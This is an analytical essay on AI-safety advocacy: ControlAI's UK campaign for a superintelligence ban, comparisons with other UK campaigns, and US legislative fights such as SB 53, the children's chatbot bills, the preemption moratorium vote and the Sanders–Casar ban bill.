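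On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed. They also wanted Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement.

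The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill that the government opposed. Fewer people signed it than the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed the statement by May. Some of those 93 may have wanted regulation but not a ban, and others may have missed the letter.

The government had refused to back a ban before the letter appeared. Figueiredo (2026) reported on 8 September, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government was leaving room for narrower measures on national security and that the bill was unlikely to become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose private member's bills to raise awareness.

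Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the debate on a bill's main principles, on 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate due six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems, so MPs probably did not debate the bill on the 13th. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use the later debate to call for binding regulation and for restrictions on what he termed "runaway machine intelligence".

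### How other campaigns did

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They looked at how fast each campaign recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They chose the eight for variety and say all were well known and relatively successful. The last column of the table shows the number of supporters divided by the time taken to recruit them.

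| Campaign and launch year | Support counted | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth, Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs who signed a motion | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians, 32 of them in devolved legislatures | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | about 50 signatories | 3 years | 17 |
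| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK (1986) | 375 parliamentarians in linked groups | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | not comparable |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | 12 months | not comparable |

lgonza ranks ControlAI at or near the top for the speed of recruiting MPs, but the ranking depends on which campaigns are included. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law and is probably the most similar to ControlAI of the eight campaigns, also recruited about 35 MPs a year, with one or two people working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in its first year.

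The assessment responds that ControlAI had the hardest start. When Zero Hour launched, Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, Ted Lieu of the US House was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. This is a fair point, but a new issue also has advantages. Few MPs had taken a position on superintelligence that they would have to reverse, and few had constituents who would be angry if they signed.

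The campaigns also asked for very different things. The assessment rates the commitment ControlAI asked for as high and the Big Ask's as moderate to high, although the Big Ask's 412 signatures were on an early day motion, a short text that MPs can sign but rarely debate. Politicians who sign ControlAI's statement take a real risk by letting a campaign group publish their names and photos beside the word "extinction". But the statement asks the government to keep a promise from Labour's manifesto, so one could reasonably call signing it a moderate commitment. ControlAI's lead over some of the other campaigns would then look smaller.

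The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on their draft before publication. Their figures for ControlAI come from ControlAI itself. They disclose all this and published the work partly so that others could criticise it. The numbers may well be correct, since the names are public and anyone can count them. The conflict of interest matters more for judgements such as which campaigns to include and how to rate a request. It matters most for the conclusion that giving money to ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, which a comparison of how quickly campaigns collect names cannot establish.

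### The argument over what a signature is worth

By February 2026 the campaign had 112 supporters, and Alfour cited them as proof that the experts who had warned against talking about extinction were wrong. A critic replied to him online that only 35 of the 112 were MPs, which is 5.4 per cent of the 650 members of the Commons. The rest were peers or members of the devolved legislatures.

The critic then picked five of the MPs at random and looked up what they had said about AI. One of them, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The others had said nothing, or had talked about deepfakes, fake nude pictures made with the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. Even Lake did not seem to treat AI as a main concern, and the critic doubted that any MP would put an AI takeover among their top five issues.

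The critic also pointed to an early day motion of 3 February, which 33 MPs had signed. The motion expressed concern about chatbots that encourage self-harm or pose as therapists, and asked the government to restrict children's access to them. It was about present harms and attracted almost as many MPs as ControlAI's statement, so perhaps many MPs dislike AI in general and will sign most things critical of it.

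Alfour replied that he had been trying to refute the experts' warning, not to measure ControlAI's effectiveness. The critic did not really dispute that the warning was wrong, but wanted evidence for a stronger claim in Alfour's essay, that ControlAI's approach works better than improving safety tests or funding the AI Security Institute. Even 35 MPs are enough to show that the warning was wrong, but not that ControlAI's method is the best one.

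Another reader divided political actions into "fake" ones, such as signing a vague statement, and "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The reader said politicians might take fake actions as soon as they hear about a problem, but real ones only if they accept the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that the distinction was easy to draw in hindsight. He wanted a series of public actions, each more difficult and important than the last, with signatures near the beginning.

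Later events partly support Alfour. In March, 11 MPs co-sponsored NC12. In September, Sobel introduced a ban, and more than 70 parliamentarians wrote to the prime minister to support it. In November, Lake, the only MP in the critic's sample who had spoken about superintelligence, secured a debate in the Commons chamber. Sobel and Lake have clearly done more than sign a statement. It is harder to say this of most of the others, and the largest group to back a ban was still a small minority of Parliament.

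The Big Ask is a reason not to dismiss signatures altogether. Most of the MPs who supported it did no more than sign a motion, yet the government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had also persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and assembled a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government of the day also decided to legislate, which the current government has so far declined to do in ControlAI's case.

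### Who agrees to a briefing

ControlAI's sign-up rate of 48.5 per cent applies to politicians who agreed to a meeting, and may not hold if ControlAI briefs the remaining MPs. If those who accept an invitation are more open to the subject than those who ignore it, the rate should fall as ControlAI reaches the less interested members.

The reported sign-up rate has risen so far. This is mild evidence that ControlAI has not yet run out of natural supporters, and perhaps that each new name makes it easier for the next politician to sign. But the 125 politicians who have signed are only about 9 per cent of the members of the UK's legislatures, so it may be too early for a decline to show. It would help to know how many politicians ControlAI invited, how many accepted, and how the sign-up rate changed from month to month.

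ControlAI also had no comparison group for its briefings or for the word "extinction" in its statement, so nobody knows whether opening with fraud or chatbots would have won more or fewer signatures.

ControlAI would find this hard to test even if it wanted to. Suppose that extinction briefings persuade 48.5 per cent of politicians and harm-first briefings persuade 38.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that ten-point difference, by the usual statistical standard, ControlAI would need about 380 politicians in each group. The 760 briefings would be nearly five times as many as it held in 16 months, and would have to reach more than half of all members of the UK's legislatures. It could test the invitation more easily, by sending each politician one of two versions of the first email at random and counting the replies to each.

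Without such an experiment, we can look at how Parliament treated other AI proposals. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that in March 2026 the Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. Baroness Kidron, an online safety campaigner, supported the amendment by citing tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks such as school shootings. "This is not a description of a dystopian future," she said. The government opposed her amendment, but peers also approved the government's own proposal for a power to change the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content.

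Kidron won a vote in the Lords against the government's wishes, which NC12's supporters did not manage in the Commons. This suggests, but only weakly, that arguments about concrete harms can get further in Parliament. Governments usually control the Commons and often lose votes in the Lords. Kidron was also extending a familiar kind of law to products already on sale, and the final act may still differ from what the Lords voted for.

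### Ministers and the companies

Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers, who rarely decide what becomes law. AI companies concentrate on ministers. In official disclosures for the 15 months to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other organisations that favour the industry, while ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined.

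These totals omit MPs' own meetings and informal contacts, and the authors say that ministerial meetings and parliamentary briefings are not directly comparable. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that invest in the country. The figures show that a campaign can win over many backbenchers while the people who draft government legislation hear mostly from the other side, but they do not prove that lobbying caused the government to reject Sobel's bill.

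On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" under which humans always keep control of AI systems. Independent experts would check how developers managed the risks, and developers would report incidents quickly.

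This is much closer to ControlAI's message than the government's position in September, and the letter from MPs and peers had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency in this way. But he had several other reasons to speak when he did. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had also just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis. The week before, a cyberattack in which he believed AI had played a part had forced work and pensions ministry services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports him saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

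ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before Burnham took over. The campaign may have made the subject easier for him to raise, since dozens of MPs and peers had already done so publicly, but its effect is hard to separate from that of his own experts' warnings. Burnham also offered less than the parliamentarians had requested. Their letter called for a ban, and the earlier campaign statement called for binding regulation. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in testing their models.

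## How do US groups lead with concrete harms, and what have they won?

American groups that lobby for AI safety laws mostly measure success by bills passed or defeated, while ControlAI has mostly counted signatures. A law is worth more than a signature, but it is harder to credit to a particular pitch, because dozens of groups may have worked on the same bill for different reasons. The groups also vary more in their opening arguments than the label "harm-first" suggests.

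### What each group puts first

Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI's list of policies, *Our Priorities*, begins with general requests, followed by "current harms" such as algorithmic bias, election interference and disruption to jobs, then national security and American innovation. ARI warns about misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) only under the last heading, "emerging risks", and does not mention extinction anywhere in the list.

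In *Ten Principles for AI Policy*, ARI argues that because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, the federal government needs "regulatory muscle", meaning people, institutions, processes and laws that can adapt to new risks. ARI thinks the best way to build it is to recognise AI's benefits and deal with harms AI already causes, such as nonconsensual deepfakes.

Someone who fears extinction could accept this argument about how governments learn to regulate. ARI also includes some requests about advanced systems among its general ones, rather than leaving them all until the end. One is legal protection for employees of frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models) who want to warn the public. Another is a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with those companies. Both could help prevent a catastrophe, but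 ARI presents them as useful for every AI issue.

Encode, a small advocacy group founded by Sneha Revanur, is more open about loss of control. It warns on its front page that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". It doesn't explain the order of this list, and in practice it starts with whatever harm a bill addresses. When Encode and ARI led more than 30 organisations in lobbying the House for two deepfake bills, Encode's Adam Billen began with AI-generated nudes "flooding our schools and communities". Encode also takes credit for a provision in a 2024 defence law requiring positive human action by the president to launch a nuclear weapon.

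The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 extinction statement, but the CAIS Action Fund, its arm for lobbying Congress, describes its purpose as maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* start with chip manufacturing and the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, then move to export controls and malicious use. The document refers to "global-scale risks" but doesn't mention extinction or children. It doesn't explain the order of the priorities, but the Action Fund says it wants to build bipartisan support, and both parties already care about competition with China.

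The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, is the most open of the four about extinction. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence, whose preamble mentions possible human extinction, but only after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. Its recommendations to the US Senate are more technical and include thorough testing of advanced models that anyone can download, and legal liability for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to stop others from retraining their models for illegal uses.

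The Center for AI Policy led with larger risks when it lobbied Congress. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, a request for funding, described the group's primary goal as persuading Congress to pass AI safety legislation to reduce catastrophic risk. The group has since closed, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. The closure is weak evidence of how legislators received its message, because a lobbying group needs donors as well as a persuasive argument.

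### SB 1047 and the charge of speculation

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors, which in California can include outside groups that promote a bill, included the CAIS Action Fund and Encode. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take reasonable care against "critical harms" and to be able to shut the model down. Wiener usually gave biological weapons and cyberattacks on the electricity grid as examples.

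Opponents said the bill dealt with science fiction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of the US House from California, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms people could already see, including deepfakes and discrimination. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed it. The bill drew this criticism even though it was carefully drafted and never mentioned extinction. Its opponents could see who the sponsors were and what they had said elsewhere.

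Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might give people a false sense of security about smaller models.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) followed through the legislature that June. A year later two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion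 Draft* (2026) gives its definition of catastrophic risk. All four texts cover very large harms:

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Property damage | How the harm would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | "mass casualties", with no number | at least $500 million | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
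| SB 53, 2025 | more than 50 people | more than $1 billion | expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people | at least $1 billion | such weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | more than 50 people | more than $1 billion | weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful action by a model without meaningful human oversight |

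SB 53 replaced SB 1047's "mass casualties" with a specific number of casualties and doubled the financial threshold. It kept the harms that critics had called speculative and is, if anything, more explicit about loss of control, because its definition includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislators kept SB 1047's general term in RAISE, which the Transparency Coalition described as a bill to prevent "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought much of its wording closer to SB 53.

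The requirements changed much more than the definitions. SB 53 dropped the requirements to take reasonable care and to be able to shut a model down. It mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety plans and follow them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The two bills differed in how much they required of companies and which experts backed them, as well as in how advocates presented them, so SB 53's success cannot show that the presentation made the difference.

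### One letter, from social media to catastrophic risk

A California Assembly committee analysis lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as SB 53's sponsors. It does not list the CAIS Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047. On 24 September 2025, five days before Newsom signed the bill, Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations sent him a letter about it. Many of these organisations worked on children's welfare, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education.

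The letter begins with social media. Its signatories write that the largest technology companies promised to connect young people but "irreparably damaged the lives" of a generation. They argue that policymakers failed to foresee this harm fifteen years ago, and that California should not repeat the mistake now that the same companies are leading the race to develop advanced AI.

They then describe what SB 53 would do and imagine social media companies had faced similar rules. Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, two former Facebook employees who spoke publicly about harm to young users, could have come forward years earlier without fear of retaliation. Policymakers would have known what the companies were doing, or refusing to do, to protect the public.

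The signatories then have to explain why a law inspired by harm to children should cover only the largest AI developers. They answer that many large companies are already building their most advanced AI into services that millions of young people use. The rest of their argument depends on this link between the children in the first paragraph and the frontier models in the bill.

Most of the second half goes through the experts' report and matches each recommendation to a part of SB 53:

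- the experts wanted companies to be open about risks, and the bill requires safety protocols for the most severe ones;
- they wanted openness about assessments before release, and the bill requires companies to publish the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- they wanted a system for reporting adverse events, and the bill requires reports of critical safety incidents;
- they wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the bill protects employees who report evidence of catastrophic risks.

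The signatories first mention "catastrophic risk" in this half of the letter and never define it. They close by returning to the harm that social media did to children.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed children one at a time would probably never reach that threshold, though someone who had read only the letter might expect SB 53 to protect a teenager from one. But the signatories argue mainly that the public needs early warning, and the comparison with social media supports this. That comparison works better for Google and Meta than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not build the social networks of fifteen years ago.

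Newsom may not have needed the part about children, because he had commissioned the report and could see from the point-by-point comparison that the bill followed his own experts' advice. That opening probably did more to bring in the other signatories, since an organisation that works on suicide prevention or children's media has a more obvious reason to sign a letter about social media than one about biological weapons.

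### Laws on children's chatbots

Supporters of SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, could point directly to an example of the harm it addressed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot on the service Character.AI. When she sued the company in 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for action in much the same terms as the later SB 53 letter, and Carson said that lawmakers had "buried their heads in the sand" over social media. Garcia then testified in the California Assembly. Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* records her saying that her son might still be alive if a law like this had been in force and the chatbot had had suicide protocols.

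Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could rule out certain foreseeable harms. He feared it might amount to a ban on young people using them. According to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, the bill's supporters included parents across the state, a paediatricians' association and Encode.

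Newsom decided four bills in just over a year, two on catastrophic risk and two on children's chatbots. In each pair, he signed the bill that required less of companies and vetoed the one that required more. He signed SB 53 although the danger it addressed was remote, and vetoed AB 1064 although the victims it described were children. Four decisions by one governor are not much evidence, and the bills differed in other ways, but they suggest that how much advocates ask for can matter more than which harm they describe.

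California legislators tried again in 2026 with SB 1119 and AB 2023. In April, Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026) announced that the bills' authors had appeared with Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he had. The bills would require annual risk assessments, parental controls and limits on use. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 1119 would also require independent audits and let injured children sue. The analysis lists Encode as a supporter and the Children's Advocacy Institute as an opponent, although both had signed the SB 53 letter, so groups that agree on which harm is urgent can evidently still disagree about what the law should require.

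In April 2026, families who say that chatbots harmed their children also wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees that were considering how strictly to regulate chatbots, as reported in Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Brandie Nonnecke, ARI's senior director of policy, calls for a general legal duty on developers to assess foreseeable risks, put safeguards in place and keep watching for new harms. She compares chatbots with children's toys, which the law already regulates to keep children safe.

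Children's use of AI chatbots brings together organisations that rarely lobby on the same side. The bill's supporters, listed in the announcement *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids' AI Chatbot Use* from Senator Curtis's office, include ARI, the American Federation of Teachers, a labour union, and Citizens for Renewing America, a conservative group. One of the bill's authors is Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican senator who had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

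Congress has been slower to pass bills than to introduce them. The clearest federal success for the concrete-harms approach is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. It was one of the two deepfake bills that Encode and ARI lobbied for, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied this moratorium to federal broadband funding. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin is the most impressive figure US groups can cite, but it needs some explanation.

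Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children's safety laws and musicians' rights over their voices and likenesses. On the Sunday before the vote, she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that the revised text cut the moratorium to five years, put only money from a new $500 million fund at risk for states that disobeyed, and exempted several kinds of general law, including those on children's online safety.

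To qualify for the exceptions, states would have to prove that such laws placed no "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as more than 130 groups pointed out in a letter that MacKenzie quotes in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*. ARI sent out the letter and offered to put journalists in touch with bereaved parents. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, had published an analysis on Sunday night showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. The conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis were reportedly calling Blackburn's office at the same time.

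Blackburn abandoned the compromise late on Monday, saying the moratorium could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Issue One, a political reform group, credits the amendment to her, Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. Cruz saw that he would lose and supported the amendment himself.

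Children and creators were central to this, but other arguments helped. Republican governors and state legislators objected to Washington overriding the states. A letter on Senator Blackburn's office website combined that objection with concrete harms, defending states as "laboratories of democracy" and then describing deepfake pornography and children's relationships with chatbots. Many opponents also disliked Congress blocking state laws without passing anything to replace them. In MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, Carson said the moratorium had threatened "so many laws important to voters" that it mobilised people across the country.

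Safety groups mainly contributed organisation and legal analysis. ARI says it helped assemble the 130 groups, a second coalition of 260 state legislators and more than 25,000 petitions from voters. According to Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the legislators' letter to Congress, and Encode, Common Sense Media and other groups also helped organise it. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy organisation, also put together a coalition of more than 140 groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

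The final count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* calls the result a narrow escape, because a day earlier the compromise had looked likely to hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the one senator who voted no was opposing every amendment on principle. He also accepts an account from Neil Chilson, a Republican technology policy expert, that leaders arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face once they knew they would lose. If so, the vote doesn't show how many senators cared about AI safety.

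Transformer credits the safety groups with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but calls the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the moratorium as long as it exempted laws protecting children and creators. The newsletter's author thinks a moratorium only on laws like SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks, would probably have passed.

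Mowshowitz likewise found that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan had mentioned catastrophic risk, though Mowshowitz presumes that it influenced some people in the background. He warns against copying the tactic to pass a law. In his view, opponents of a bad bill can use every objection that anyone has, but advocates of a good bill should state what they actually want it to achieve. One reader replied that the obvious lesson was the opposite, that a bill needs a giant coalition and whatever arguments will attract one. The SB 53 letter gives the reader's view a little support, since its opening about children helped build a coalition for a bill on catastrophic risk, but the letter also stated what the bill would do.

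### Federal preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption have since learned not to target state laws that protect children. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House released a framework that asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws but also promised to protect children. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) suggests that the White House designed the framework to win over sceptical members of both parties. House Democrat Josh Gottheimer objected that it failed to hold AI companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children".

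The Great American AI Act made the same separation. States would have kept the power to regulate how people use AI, but for three years they would have lost the power to regulate how companies build it. The draft offered federal safety rules in return. House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Carson opposed it too. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, he praised state lawmakers for "fighting for families and communities" and said that tying their hands would be a mistake. He used the language of concrete harms to defend the states' power over AI development, which the draft would have suspended.

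Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills, and in July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The act would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve their protections for minors (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By then Illinois had passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers and which Encode calls the strongest of the three laws.

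These exemptions fit Transformer's view that children's laws have more political protection than laws on extreme risks. They don't prove that a moratorium on only the extreme-risk laws would have passed in 2025, because the FRONTIER Act offers federal safety rules in exchange and still had not become law by the start of December 2026.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the act to override only state laws weaker than its own. Obernolte had not agreed. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, congressional preemption is far less likely under the new majority, and bipartisan measures such as children's online safety have the best chance of becoming law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points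 out that Trump could still veto any bill.

On 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, proposed instead that states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he opposed freezing state laws for three years while Congress worked out how to handle those risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He had withdrawn his bill on AI companies' safety protocols earlier in the year and planned to bring it back in Utah's next session.

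## Does the explicit message work outside the United Kingdom?

ControlAI has taken its briefings to the United States, Canada and Germany, with far fewer people than it uses in London. By spring 2026, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees had met 18 members of the US Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. Congress has 535 voting members, so this was roughly one office in six. In March 2026, Andrea Miotti wrote that early results abroad showed the group's "playbook can be replicated across borders".

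ControlAI can evidently get meetings abroad. But the UK campaign's main result was a list of political signatories, and lgonza reports no such list for Congress. About half of the UK politicians signed after a briefing, and there is no equivalent figure for the 18 Americans. ControlAI also seems to have dealt mostly with aides, who cannot commit a member to anything and must pass the argument on, so García Martínez's rule of using only arguments others can repeat probably matters even more in Washington than in London.

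ControlAI's supporters also write to Congress. About three-quarters of the more than 200,000 people on the group's mailing list are American. Miotti counts over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers up to January 2026. UK subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, so most of the messages presumably went to Congress, at an average of nearly 300 per member. Their effect is unclear, and such emails won few signatures in the UK.

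US senators had heard the extinction claim before ControlAI arrived. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman his earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. The claim was explicit and came from the head of a leading AI company, but Blumenthal, who took AI seriously, still interpreted it as a point about employment. Advocates who open with extinction may have to explain that they mean it literally.

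### What ControlAI asks Americans for

In the months before September 2026, ControlAI gave a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says the bill would prohibit superintelligence but let companies continue other AI development "for defence and competitiveness". He still opens with extinction, then adds arguments suited to an American audience. He argues that superintelligence would undermine every nation's sovereignty, "America included", and that an international ban would not need a global regulator, because a coalition of countries could enforce it through deterrence and control over the supply of advanced chips.

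These additions answer the question an American lawmaker is most likely to ask, which is what happens if China carries on. The answer holds only if the coalition can detect a secret Chinese project and is willing to act against it, and a sceptical lawmaker could doubt both.

Miotti also cites the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This goes much further than the 2023 statement. Miotti names three signatories to show the political range of support for the 2025 statement: Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

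A Republican aide who thought a ban was a left-wing idea might reconsider on seeing Bannon's name, and Mullen's name makes it harder to call the idea naive about defence. But none of the three holds elected office. They can sign without voting on a bill or defending a seat, so their signatures are weak evidence of what a serving member of Congress would do.

### The bill from Sanders and Casar

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, took up the issue of superintelligence partly through data centres. In March 2026 he drafted a bill to stop the construction of new ones until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill's first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI (Sanders, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional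 Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later. It has four main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules;
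- a requirement that companies then submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them;
- a US policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence, backed by measures such as export controls.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, which is a much higher bar and closer to the usual meaning of the word. A system can also qualify by having "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government.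 SB 53 and Sobel's UK bill describe the danger in terms of casualties, damage or national security, but Sanders and Casar put something very close to the extinction claim into the definition.

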